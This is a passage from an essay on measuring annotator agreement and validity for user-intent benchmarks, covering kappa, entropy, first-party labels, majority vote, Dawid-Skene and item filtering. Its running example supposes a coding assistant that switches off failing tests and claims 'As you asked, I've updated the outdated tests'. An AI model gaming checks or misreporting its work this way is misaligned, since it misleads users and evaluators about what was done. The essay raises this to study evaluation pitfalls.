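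The bands also suggest more precision than small samples allow. In the 100-message example, changing a single no to match the other annotator's yes would have raised kappa from 0.29 (fair) to 0.42 (moderate). A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.29 runs from just below zero to about 0.65, which overlaps four of the five bands.

Some projects instead require a minimum level of raw agreement. Before studying about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 with its model Claude, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels in a public dataset. Whether 80% is good depends on how often each label occurs. In the 100-message example, a model that always answered "no" would agree with each annotator on 94% of messages.

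A threshold also gives researchers a reason to recheck the disagreements that keep them below it. In a case reported in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), an annotator and an automated classifier of intent disagreed on 13 of 98 model outputs, for a kappa of 0.713. The annotator then re-examined only those 13 and changed 10 of them to match the classifier, which raised kappa to 0.936. The paper does not treat this increase as evidence of reliability, because agreement could only go up under that procedure. Rechecking some of the 85 outputs on which they had agreed might have produced new disagreements.

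### What the average hides

Two benchmarks can have identical agreement statistics but need different treatment. Suppose each has 100 yes-or-no items, ten annotators label every item, and yes and no are equally common overall. In one benchmark, 50 items are unanimous and 50 split five to five. In the other, 50 items split nine to one and 50 split eight to two. Average pairwise agreement is 0.72 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 in both.

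In the benchmark with the even splits, half the items have no majority, so any gold label for them is arbitrary. In the other benchmark, every item has a clear leading answer, and a modest rate of careless errors could explain most of the disagreement. A builder who knows only that kappa is 0.44 can't tell which of these benchmarks they have.

Disagreement tends to concentrate in particular items. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two research assistants classified users' intent in 1,600 sessions on a chatbot platform with a kappa of 0.842, which is in the top band of Landis and Koch's scale. Most of their disagreements involved opening messages that were brief or ambiguous or had several intents. The login message is brief and ambiguous, and so are many of the requests an intent benchmark most needs to test a model on. A kappa of 0.842 across the whole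 dataset is weak evidence that the labels on those items are sound.

The remedy is to publish a number for each item. The usual choice is entropy, which measures how spread out the votes are:

H(i) = − Σ p(i, k) × log2 p(i, k)

Here p(i, k) is the vote share of label k on item i. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when every label gets the same share. With vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the login item has an entropy of 1.30 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three options. Ohman and Koufakou use a similar measure, the average of p × (1 − p) over the labels, which is 0.18 for the login item. They also measure how little the label sets overlap when annotators can give several labels. If one annotator ticks A and B and another ticks only A, the sets share one label out of two, so the disagreement is 0.5.

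Per-item measures can rank items differently. An item with five votes for A and five for B has an entropy of 1.00, which makes it less contested than the login item, whose votes cover all three options. It is more contested when measured by the gap between the two leading answers, which is zero for this item and 0.3 for the login item. The gap is more useful to a builder who has to pick one gold label, and entropy is more useful to one who wants to know how many readings a message supports.

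Both measures need more annotators than most datasets have. If the login item's vote shares reflect how people in general would answer, three randomly chosen annotators would all agree about 24% of the time (0.6³ + 0.3³ + 0.1³), and the item would have an entropy of 0 even though people disagree about it. With two annotators, this would happen 46% of the time.

Entropy also can't separate error from ambiguity. The lone vote for C adds the same amount of entropy whether the annotator misclicked or had a good reason, and more votes wouldn't show which happened. Even high agreement doesn't ensure validity, as Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) warn in *Common Law Annotations*.

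### How OpenAI checked its intent classifier

The most widely cited figures on what chatbot users want come from labels of this kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used a language model to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages by intent. The model received up to ten earlier messages as context for each one. It labelled 49% of messages "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% "doing" (requesting that ChatGPT perform a task) and 11% "expressing" (neither).

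For privacy reasons, nobody on the research team read the messages, so the team couldn't check the labels directly. Chatterji and colleagues instead tested their prompts on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share, and compared the model's labels with people's. They report that the model's guesses "correlate highly with human guesses from the same prompt". The validation used 149 conversations, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post on the paper's methods. The human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.46 on the topic of a conversation, but only 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer.

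Those two kappas are for the study's other classifiers, so they don't measure agreement on asking, doing and expressing. They show how much agreement can vary between questions about the same conversations. Some messages are also hard to classify as asking or doing. When Thoughtful Technologist tried the prompt, a question about how an email could look more professional was labelled as asking, though the user may well have wanted a rewritten email.

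In a separate study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) later applied the classifier to 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and checked its labels against human ones. They found that expressing had grown to roughly a fifth or more of conversations in every country.

A finding like that depends on the classifier's errors on one label, which a single agreement figure for all three labels can hide. In a hypothetical case, the classifier catches 80% of the conversations that people would label expressing, but people would agree with only 40% of its expressing labels. It would then apply the label to twice as many conversations as people would (0.8 / 0.4), so a reported 20% would correspond to 10%. The growth could still be real if the errors didn't become more common over time.

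Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that WildChat's users chose an unusual interface and are more technical than most. Annotators' agreement when validating on WildChat may therefore differ from their agreement on ordinary ChatGPT messages. Kappa would change with the mix of intents even if the annotators were equally good at labeling both.

Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never observe the user's actual intention, and they present the results as the best guesses a person would make. OpenAI has since used the same prompt for monthly statistics up to December 2025, and describes the categories as inferred, not self-reported. In the terms used here, the model is imitating third-party labels.

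The categories are also broad, which makes agreement easier. The login message is a request to perform a task, so all ten annotators would presumably label it "doing", with an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. But their pairwise agreement is 0.40 on whether the user wants the code repaired, the tests updated or the failures switched off.

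## How outside annotators compare with the user's own account

Annotators can agree about what a user wants and all be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need labels for the same text from both its writers and outsiders. The few studies with both mostly concern search queries, emotions and sarcasm, not requests to an assistant. But unlike agreement statistics, they measure validity directly.

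### Searchers who labelled their own queries

A search query is the closest of these to the login message, because it is also a short request to a machine. *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared searchers' labels for their own queries with those of outside assessors. The searchers were 11 academics who each installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google queries. From time to time, they labelled their queries from the previous 48 hours (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012, *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*). They could leave out any query they wanted to keep private, and they labelled 605 in total, on seven dimensions. Four of the 2013 paper's authors then acted as outside assessors, and at least two of them labelled each query.

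The table gives the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of assessors, and between an assessor and the searcher.

| Dimension | Between assessors (reliability) | Assessor and searcher (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type (find information, do a task or reach a known site) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of result (text, image, video or map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Importance of a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
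| Time sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Location sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

In the study by Verberne and colleagues, assessors reached a kappa of 0.4 with one another on four dimensions, but with the searcher on only two. Assessors agreed with one another to a similar degree on topic (0.56) and time sensitivity (0.48), so their labels alone would have given similar grounds for trusting both. But they agreed fairly well with the searchers' own labels only on topic, not on time sensitivity.

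The wording of the queries explains some of this. Searchers marked 90 queries as highly time-sensitive, but only 2 of those contained a word related to time. None of the 33 queries from people who wanted an image included "image" or "picture", and one was just "photosynthesis". Two sensible assessors would probably agree that this searcher wanted text, even though the searcher wanted an image.

If assessors made their mistakes independently, they would agree with the searcher more often than with one another. Suppose two assessors each match the searcher on 80% of yes-or-no questions. They would agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. In the real data, assessors agreed with one another more than with the searcher on six of the seven dimensions, so they must have shared something that the searchers lacked.

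The assessors may have shared an understanding of the labels that the searchers lacked, because they had designed the classification scheme, whereas the searchers had a one-line explanation of each dimension and three practice queries. Some of the gap could therefore reflect different ideas of what "time-sensitive" means rather than a misunderstanding of the query. The very low kappa for action type should also be read cautiously, because searchers marked about 90% of their queries as looking for information, and such lopsided data can depress kappa. This affects both columns, so comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

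Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement between annotators as a substitute for validity. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators who saw only the prompt reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether it was harmful, almost the same as the assessors' 0.56 for topic and not far from their 0.48 for time sensitivity. Nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they meant, so the kappa can't show whether the harm labels are more like the topic labels or the time sensitivity labels.

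### Are searchers better judges than outsiders?

The comparison with searchers assumes that the searchers' labels are right. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested this assumption using a standard that didn't depend on anyone's account of their intent. Paid assessors contributed 23,530 queries from their own search histories. Assessors then compared two lists of ten results for a query and picked the one they would prefer if they had issued the query. In five experiments, Chouldechova and Mease built one list to be worse on average, for example by moving lower-ranked results up. The query's contributor and up to five others judged the lists without being shown whose query it was.

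Owners scored higher than non-owners at picking the better list in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The difference was small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but using owners could greatly reduce the number of annotators needed. In one experiment, where the worse list came from deleting the third word of a long query, detecting the difference in quality took 24 owners or 43 non-owners. In another, using owners did not reduce the number needed.

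One of the experiments largely rules out the possibility that owners simply recognised results they had seen before. Both lists differed from Google's original ranking in every position but the first, and owners still did significantly better. So people seem to know something useful about their own requests that others can't infer from the words. But that knowledge may matter less for comparing systems than for judging single items. Chouldechova and Mease cite an earlier study by Ellen Voorhees, who found that using the topic's author as the assessor made no substantial difference to how retrieval systems compared with one another.

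Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) are much less positive about searchers' labels in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*. They surveyed 549 users of a German search portal right after a search and compared their answers with crowd workers' labels for the same queries. Only 11% matched on every category. The crowd workers classed at least 68% of the queries as attempts to reach a particular website, while 35% of the searchers described their own queries that way.

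Some of the searchers' answers are hard to believe. For instance, an answer about the query "Facebook.com" counted as implausible if the searcher didn't say they were trying to reach a site they already knew. Such checks left only 260 of the 549 responses, or 47%. Click records also supported the crowd workers' labels. Among queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, both crowd workers had labelled 81% as attempts to reach a particular site.

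The plausibility checks rely on an outsider's view of what a query like "eBay" must mean, so they remove some cases in which the searcher might have had an unusual purpose. Click records combine many people's behaviour, so they can't show what any one person wanted.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that searchers may have misunderstood the questions, or not known consistently what they were looking for. Misunderstanding seems the likelier explanation for most of the odd answers. Someone who opens Facebook to message a friend knows what they want, but may not know whether a researcher would call it "navigational" or "transactional". People have special authority about what they wanted, but not about which of a researcher's categories it belongs to, so it would be better to ask the login user "Should anything on the login page change?" than whether the request was for code repair or test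 maintenance.

### Feelings and sarcasm

In the study by Li and colleagues, the 123 social media users labelled 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the user's age group, gender and race (the in-group), and three differed on at least two of these (the out-group). When their labels were compared with the users' own, the average F1 was 0.32 for in-group annotators and 0.28 for out-group annotators, so sharing a background with the user helped only a little.

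Five language models scored 0.40. Their precision was the same as the in-group's, at 0.38, but their recall was higher, at 0.50 against 0.29. The models found more of the emotions the author had reported, but an emotion they named was no more likely to be correct. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all available by 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

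The low scores also exaggerate how badly outsiders understood the posts. With 28 options, an annotator who chooses "joy" when the author chose "excitement" gets no credit. The authors' labels weren't all reliable either. Li and colleagues thought some were spurious but kept them because nobody could check them from outside. Most of these were on posts where annotators and authors disagreed strongly. Other posts gave readers little evidence of the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki and reported love, excitement and optimism, none of which the text mentioned.

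*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with much more text. Ten reasoning models used private Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents to predict how the adolescents had answered eight questionnaires. The predictions distinguished between participants only where the answer depended largely on visible events. With the more targeted of two ways of searching the messages, predictions correlated with the adolescents' answers at 0.38 for how often they discussed mental health problems online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. On the other five questionnaires, which covered matters such as social support and belonging, correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06.

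The models often took a supportive message as proof that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent reported otherwise. Searching more precisely for relevant messages improved most predictions but made those about support worse. This suggests that finding the evidence was not the only obstacle. The questionnaire measured how the adolescent had experienced friends' support, not what the friends had offered in their messages.

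Other models might do better. For privacy reasons, Ding and colleagues used open models they could run on their own secure system, and none was among the strongest of late 2026. The models also saw only 30 days of messages from one app, while a teenager's support may come from people at home or at school. There is no human baseline, because nobody on the team read the messages. Still, an evaluator of coding assistants could expect a similar divide, since a log can show that the user opened the test file three times but not whether they were worried about the tests.

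Sarcasm is closer to intent than emotion is, since a sarcastic writer intends the reader to take the words a certain way. For *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), Twitter users each supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones from their own accounts, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rephrased it sincerely. Three outsiders labelled each tweet in a test set, with the label decided by majority vote. The outsiders recognised 61 of the 87 tweets meant sarcastically. They also labelled 50 of the 372 sincere tweets as sarcastic, so 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. Their F1 was 0.62.

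Reliability and validity showed the reverse of the pattern in the search study. Pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.36 to 0.39, but the kappa between their majority vote and the authors works out at 0.51. A majority vote cancels some of the mistakes that annotators make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share. A majority label can therefore be fairly valid when annotators agree only modestly, and poor when they agree closely.

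These tweets may have been easier than usual, because the people who wrote them picked them as examples of sarcasm. A linguist had removed tweets whose writers gave unclear or unconvincing explanations, so an outsider had overruled some of the writers' own labels before the comparison began.

The source of the labels also affects models' scores. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, had people write replies to imagined situations and rate their own sarcasm, then had other people rate the same replies. Both groups judged about a third of the 7,040 replies to be sarcastic (31% and 34%), but models did consistently better when trained and tested on the outsiders' labels than on the writers'. This makes sense, because outsiders judge only the text, which the model also sees, while a writer's label can depend on things the text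 leaves out. Pooled ratings from several outsiders may also be less noisy than one writer's rating. In either case, a high score against outsiders' labels mainly shows that a model can predict how readers will interpret a text.

### Missing information and wrong inference

When an outsider gets a user's intent wrong, the text may have lacked a necessary fact, or the outsider may have reasoned badly from what was there. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, use video to separate these causes. In their recorded conversations, one person searched a building while another directed them remotely with an incomplete map. For each of 1,142 utterances in six conversations, annotators recorded what both people believed, wanted and had committed to do. One set of labels came from the transcript alone, while the reference set also drew on video from the searcher's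 head camera and the director's screen.

A reader of the transcript might record the searcher in room 2 when the searcher is in room 3. This is an error of inference if the searcher said "I'm in room 3 now", but the reader can't be blamed if the searcher walked in silently. An intent benchmark that doesn't distinguish these cases penalises a model for both.

The two people who worked from the transcript resolved all their disagreements, but a comparison of their final labels with the video-based labels flagged 1,578 discrepancies. That count is very rough because a language model made the comparison. On the one conversation where Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked its work on these labels, only 52% of the discrepancies it flagged were correct. The count is therefore too unreliable for ranking people against models, but the discrepancies were probably not all false alarms.

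Video shows what the speakers could see, but it doesn't supply a first-party label, since nobody asked them what they believed. What a person can see is strong evidence about where they think they are and much weaker evidence about what they hope to achieve. For the login message, the equivalent would be a recording of the user's screen. If it showed the user logging in successfully a minute earlier, an annotator could be fairly sure that the user thought the page worked, but would still have to guess whether the user wanted the tests updated or switched off.

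### How far to trust the user's account

Users' accounts of their own intent can be wrong in ways that outsiders' labels aren't. For example, hindsight can change what users remember wanting. If the assistant repairs the code and the demo goes badly because the tests still fail, the user may sincerely say that they had wanted the tests updated all along. Asking sooner reduces this problem. Lewandowski and colleagues surveyed users right after the search and assume that faulty recall did not affect the answers. In the study by Verberne and colleagues, searchers could wait up to two days before answering.

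Users' goals also change. Sappelli and colleagues note that the same person can issue the same query at different times with different intents, and a user's goal can also change during a single task. The login user may first want the code repaired, then learn from the assistant that the tests are out of date and want those updated instead. The user's accounts before and after this discovery would differ, but both would be correct when given. Benchmark designers should record when they asked the user, and compare the assistant's action with what the user wanted when the assistant acted.

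A more basic worry is that people have limited insight into their own minds. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed this by asking people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, an experiment Wu (2026) describes in *Aligning to Illusions*. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Instead, they cited differences in quality that didn't exist.

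This is strong evidence against trusting people's explanations of why they prefer something, but much weaker evidence against trusting their reports of what they want. The stocking shoppers were wrong about what had caused their choice, but they knew which pair they had chosen. Likewise, the login user may know that they want the tests changed without knowing why the tests annoy them more than the code does.

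Wu's own experiment is more troubling because it concerns the choice itself. Fifty people picked the better of two AI responses, then justified their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice in 91% of these trials. One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

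The participants were judging unfamiliar text with nothing at stake, and they could not see the two responses side by side when they justified their choice. About 40% also showed some awareness of the swaps. A developer who asked for a repair and finds the tests deleted has far more reason to object than they did. Still, the result suggests that an assistant's answer can influence the user's account. If the assistant reports, "As you asked, I've updated the outdated tests", a user who had no firm view may accept that they asked for this.

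Approval is even weaker evidence. *GAUGE* (2026) examined 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users, with a separate check of whether the agent had completed the task. Three people rated how satisfying each conversation was. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79), but their ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had completed the task. The same was true of ratings of how clear, respectful and helpful the agents seemed. For all 25 agents tested, satisfaction as rated by a language model was higher than the success rate.

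The raters were outsiders, so the result doesn't directly measure how real users respond. Real users may know more about whether they got what they wanted, but often they can't tell either. The login user has good reason to be pleased when all the test failures disappear, whether the assistant fixed the code or turned off the tests. If an evaluator treats that user's "Great, thanks!" as a first-party label, an assistant that turned off the tests gets credit for understanding the user.

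### When the user's account should come first

The user's account of what they had in mind should outrank any number of annotators if the user gave it before seeing the assistant's work, answered a plain question about outcomes, and had no reason to mislead. Suppose the login user writes, before the assistant starts, "The page is fine, but the tests still look for the old button." That user's intent is then labeled B, updating the tests. The six votes for A, repairing the code, are still useful evidence of how other people read the message, but they are no reason to doubt the user.

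An account the user gives afterwards deserves less weight, particularly if it matches what the assistant has just claimed to have done. It can still settle the matter when it is a specific objection to what the assistant did, such as "I never wanted you to touch the tests," because an objection like this is less likely than general approval to echo the assistant's answer. If a later account conflicts with something the user wrote at the time, the benchmark should keep both and treat the item as uncertain.

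On some questions, the user has no special authority. A user who believes the login code is broken is an authority on that belief, but not on whether the code is broken. The user also can't settle what a reader could reasonably conclude from the message, since people easily forget how much they left unsaid. Some users also have a motive to misreport their intent. Someone seeking help with an attack is unlikely to label their own prompt as malicious, so for safety datasets an outside reading may be the better evidence, even though it does not record what the user intended.

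First-party labels are expensive, and the people willing to give them may not be typical. For example, the queries that assessors contributed to Chouldechova and Mease had about half the usual rate of spelling errors. But a benchmark doesn't need a first-party label for every item. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas and Craswell (2023) chose a language model and prompt that agreed with careful feedback from real searchers, then used them to label results in bulk. They report that the model was as accurate as human labellers, although simple rewordings of the prompt changed its performance unpredictably. An intent benchmark could similarly use a small first-party sample to measure how often its annotators are wrong and on which kinds of request.

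Existing text can also supply some of these labels. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which writers had named their own feelings, hid the emotion words, and had models guess them. Logs of conversations with assistants contain similar statements. If the login user's next message is "No, the page works, it's the tests that are old", evaluators can hide that message, show the model only the earlier conversation, and score its answer against the user's correction.

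## Majority-vote labels and the removal of contested items

For most benchmark items, nobody can ask the user what they meant, so the builders must derive the gold label from annotators' votes. Most use majority vote, which turns the split of six, three and one votes on the login item into the label A. Some also drop items on which annotators disagree too much, and some keep only the items that models get wrong. There is a reasonable case for each practice, but each changes what a benchmark score means.

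### When a majority is more accurate than its members

The case for majority vote rests on a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each annotator independently has the same chance p of choosing it. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one annotator, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, at least three must be right:

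10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, and adding people makes the result worse.

| Annotators | Majority right, if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The requirement is weaker when there are more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version in which annotators only have to choose the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. If 40% of people would pick the right reading of a message and 30% would pick each of two wrong ones, a large enough panel will almost certainly give the right one the most votes.

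Real panels are seldom that large, and panels of three are common. *IntentionQA*, one of the datasets that Yin and colleagues merged into *IntentGrasp*, took the majority of three votes on each question. If people in general would split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the login item, a panel of three would give A a majority 65% of the time, B 22% and C 3%, and would split three ways the other 11%. In more than a third of cases, the item would get a gold label other than A, or none, because of who happened to be on the panel.

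### When annotators share a mistake

Condorcet's assumption of independence is harder to satisfy than it looks. Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same words with similar habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes and notes that they usually make votes positively correlated, so when one person is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

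Suppose that one message in five is misleading, and that each annotator has an 80% chance of reading an ordinary message correctly but only a 30% chance with a misleading one. An annotator is then right 70% of the time on average, as in the earlier calculation, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%. As the panel grows, that figure approaches 80%, because a large panel gets nearly all the ordinary messages right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. An evaluator who hired a hundred annotators would therefore see very stable but false labels on the misleading messages.

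For the searcher who typed "photosynthesis" and wanted a picture, more assessors would only have made the wrong label more secure.

Using language models as annotators doesn't avoid the problem. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) ran 16 model configurations three times each on a set of calculation problems. On one problem, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. A vote across the models would have made that value the official answer, which is partly why the study used the textbook's printed answers where it could.

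Jury theorems also assume a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. No such answer exists if the user hasn't decided between A and B. If the label records what observers take the user to mean, a bigger panel only gives a better estimate of the share of people who read the message as A.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat conflicting annotations as one of several problems in AI development that require a collective decision. They argue that people affected by a system may have a legitimate say in how its data is labelled. That makes good sense for a label like "offensive". It fits the login item less well, because ten strangers have no stake in what one developer wants, and their votes matter only as evidence of it.

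### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Majority vote counts every annotator equally, though some are more careful than others. One annotator who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of five who are each right 70% of the time. But it is hard to identify the good annotators when nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a solution in 1979, which they had developed for combining doctors' assessments of the same patients. It estimates the answers and the annotators' reliability together:

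1. Start with a guess about each item, usually the vote shares. For the login item, that is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate each annotator's habits from the whole dataset: how often they say A, B or C when the answer is A, and likewise when it is B or C. Estimate how common each answer is overall, too.
3. Use the habits to revise the guess about each item, giving more weight to labels from annotators who seem reliable.
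4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then take the most probable answer for each item.

If p(k) is how common answer k is, and π(j, k, l) is the estimated chance that annotator j gives label l when the true answer is k, then the revised probability in step 3 is

T(i, k) ∝ p(k) × Π π(j, k, l(i, j))

where l(i, j) is the label that annotator j gave item i, Π means multiplying over all the annotators of that item, and the results are scaled so that they add up to 1.

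Weighting votes by each person's error rates can overturn a majority. Suppose the six people who chose A on the login item choose A 80% of the time when A is correct, but also 60% of the time when B is correct. Each of their votes multiplies the odds of A over B by only 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, and all six together multiply them by 5.6. The three who chose B are more discriminating, choosing B 60% of the time when B is correct and 20% of the time when A is correct. Each of their votes multiplies the odds of B over A by 3, and all three together multiply them by 27. If A and B are equally common and we leave C aside, the odds favour B by 27 to 5.6, a probability of 83%.

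This works well when annotators differ in care or skill and their errors are unrelated. But the algorithm's only evidence about the truth is the annotators' agreement. If most of them tend to blame the code, step 1 makes their shared reading the provisional truth, and step 2 then scores anyone who blames the tests as unreliable. Multiplying the votes together also treats them as separate pieces of evidence, so when six people miss the same detail, their shared mistake counts six times.

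Dawid-Skene assumes that each item has one true answer, so it can only treat an annotator's consistent, defensible alternative reading as a tendency to err. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used the algorithm both to choose labels and to monitor annotators, and requested replacement annotations when someone's work diverged too far from the model's predictions. This is a sensible way to catch annotators who have stopped reading, but it would also catch those who disagree for a good reason, such as an engineer with grounds to suspect the tests.

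A builder who has first-party labels for a few items can reduce these risks by fixing the answers to those items in advance. Step 2 then measures annotators partly against what users wanted, so it can count a habit that most annotators share as an error.

### Looking for the answer that is more popular than expected

Sometimes only a minority gives the right answer, because they know something the others don't. Dawid-Skene can help if the same people are well informed across many items, but not if different people notice the crucial detail each time. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a method that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that got more votes than people predicted.

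Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and the method picks it. Across their tests, which included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

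For the login item, suppose the user had mentioned earlier that the page was redesigned, and only the three annotators who chose B noticed. The six who chose A expect almost everyone to choose A. The three who chose B suspect that most people will miss the remark, so they also predict many votes for A. If the average prediction is 75% for A, 15% for B and 10% for C, and the actual votes are 60%, 30% and 10%, the method selects B because it is the only answer that got more votes than predicted.

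The method depends on the minority's confidence being justified. An engineer who always blames the tests, and knows that colleagues don't, will also choose B while predicting that few others will. A few such people could make B surprisingly popular when it is wrong. The method also can't recover something that no annotator knows. If the user privately wants the failing tests switched off because the demo is in twenty minutes, the annotators' predictions won't reveal it.

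The surprisingly popular method seems most useful for items with a detail that is easy to miss. For those items, asking each annotator one extra question adds little work, and a mismatch between votes and predictions is a good reason to reread the item, even if the builder doesn't adopt the surprisingly popular answer outright.

### Why a model can look better than people

Once A is the gold label, a model that answers A scores 1 on the login item, while the ten annotators average 0.6. Comparing the model with a person's answer instead of the gold label doesn't fully remove its advantage. If people in general would split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that always says A matches a randomly chosen annotator 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen annotators match each other less often:

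0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

(This is a little above the 0.40 for the ten actual annotators, where nobody can be paired with themselves.)

The model is 14 percentage points ahead because it gives the most popular answer every time, while each person gives their own reading, and this takes no understanding of the user that people lack. Two people match with probability Σ p(k)², which can't exceed the largest vote share, because each p(k) in the sum is multiplied by a number no larger than that share. The probability equals the largest share only when everyone agrees or when the votes are split evenly among the options that got any, so the model has an advantage on every other item.

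So a report that a model "agrees with humans more than humans agree with each other" may be accurate and still be weak evidence that the model grasps intent. Predicting the majority does take skill, because a model has to know how people usually read such messages. But on an item where the user wanted B, a model that correctly understood the user would match a random annotator only 30% of the time, while a model that wrongly chose the majority reading would match 60% of the time. Scoring against the full distribution of votes stops rewarding a model for being certain of the majority reading, but it doesn't reward the model that understood the user either.

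The same mismatch can distort benchmarks' published human scores. If a paper scores models against majority labels but uses agreement between two annotators as its human baseline, it compares a figure like the 60% with one like the 46% and understates human performance.

### Dropping the items people disagree on

Benchmark builders who distrust majority labels on contested items often remove those items. For example, Yadav and colleagues report how much they removed from *DialToM* and argue that this improved the benchmark.

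The benchmark draws on real conversations from motivational interviewing (a style of counselling), emotional support and charity fundraising. It has two kinds of item, both with four options. In a retrospective item, the model being tested reads part of a conversation and answers a question about one speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In a prospective item, it reads a description of the speaker's mental state in those six respects, without the conversation, and chooses the continuation that fits. One of the continuations is what the people actually said next. The language model GPT-4o wrote the mental-state descriptions and the wrong options.

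Next, 22 paid verifiers checked whether the intended answer was the only correct one, and Yadav and colleagues combined their judgements using Dawid-Skene. They kept 83.25% of the retrospective items that were checked but only 54.3% of the prospective ones. The second figure is an average across three kinds of conversation, including motivational interviewing, where they kept just 136 of 400 items. Agreement among the verifiers, measured by AC1, was about 0.9 on retrospective items and between 0.45 and 0.68 on prospective ones.

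Yadav and colleagues describe the low retention as a sign of quality. They designed the wrong continuations to closely resemble the right one, so they expected ordinary verifiers to disagree about borderline cases. They preferred a smaller set of clear items to a larger set of doubtful ones. To show that the remaining items have clear answers, they gave 20 of them to two specialists. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, and a co-author with experience of coding such conversations got 16.

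This defence is valid but limited. A model that fails a contested item may only have sided with the minority, so dropping these items makes each remaining failure stronger evidence of a mistake. The counsellor's perfect score also shows that someone with the right training can solve the items.

The specialists' answers don't show that the items are "entirely clear and unambiguous" to specialists, as the paper claims. One of the two specialists gave a different answer on 4 of the 20 items, and even the perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. All 20 items came from one of the three kinds of conversation. More importantly, the specialists saw only items that had passed the filter. Giving them a sample of the discarded items would have shown whether the counsellor could solve those too. If so, the discarded items were hard but fair, and the filter was removing items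 that take expertise. If the counsellor couldn't choose an answer, they were ambiguous.

The models' results leave a similar doubt. On the prospective items, most of the 14 models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1 scored between 6% and 13%. When unrelated continuations replaced the carefully written wrong options, GPT-4.1 rose to between 64% and 91%. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on shallow cues. But a score far below chance means that a model systematically picks wrong options over the right one, and GPT-4o wrote both those options and the mental-state descriptions. Its continuations could easily fit its own descriptions more closely than what a real person said next.

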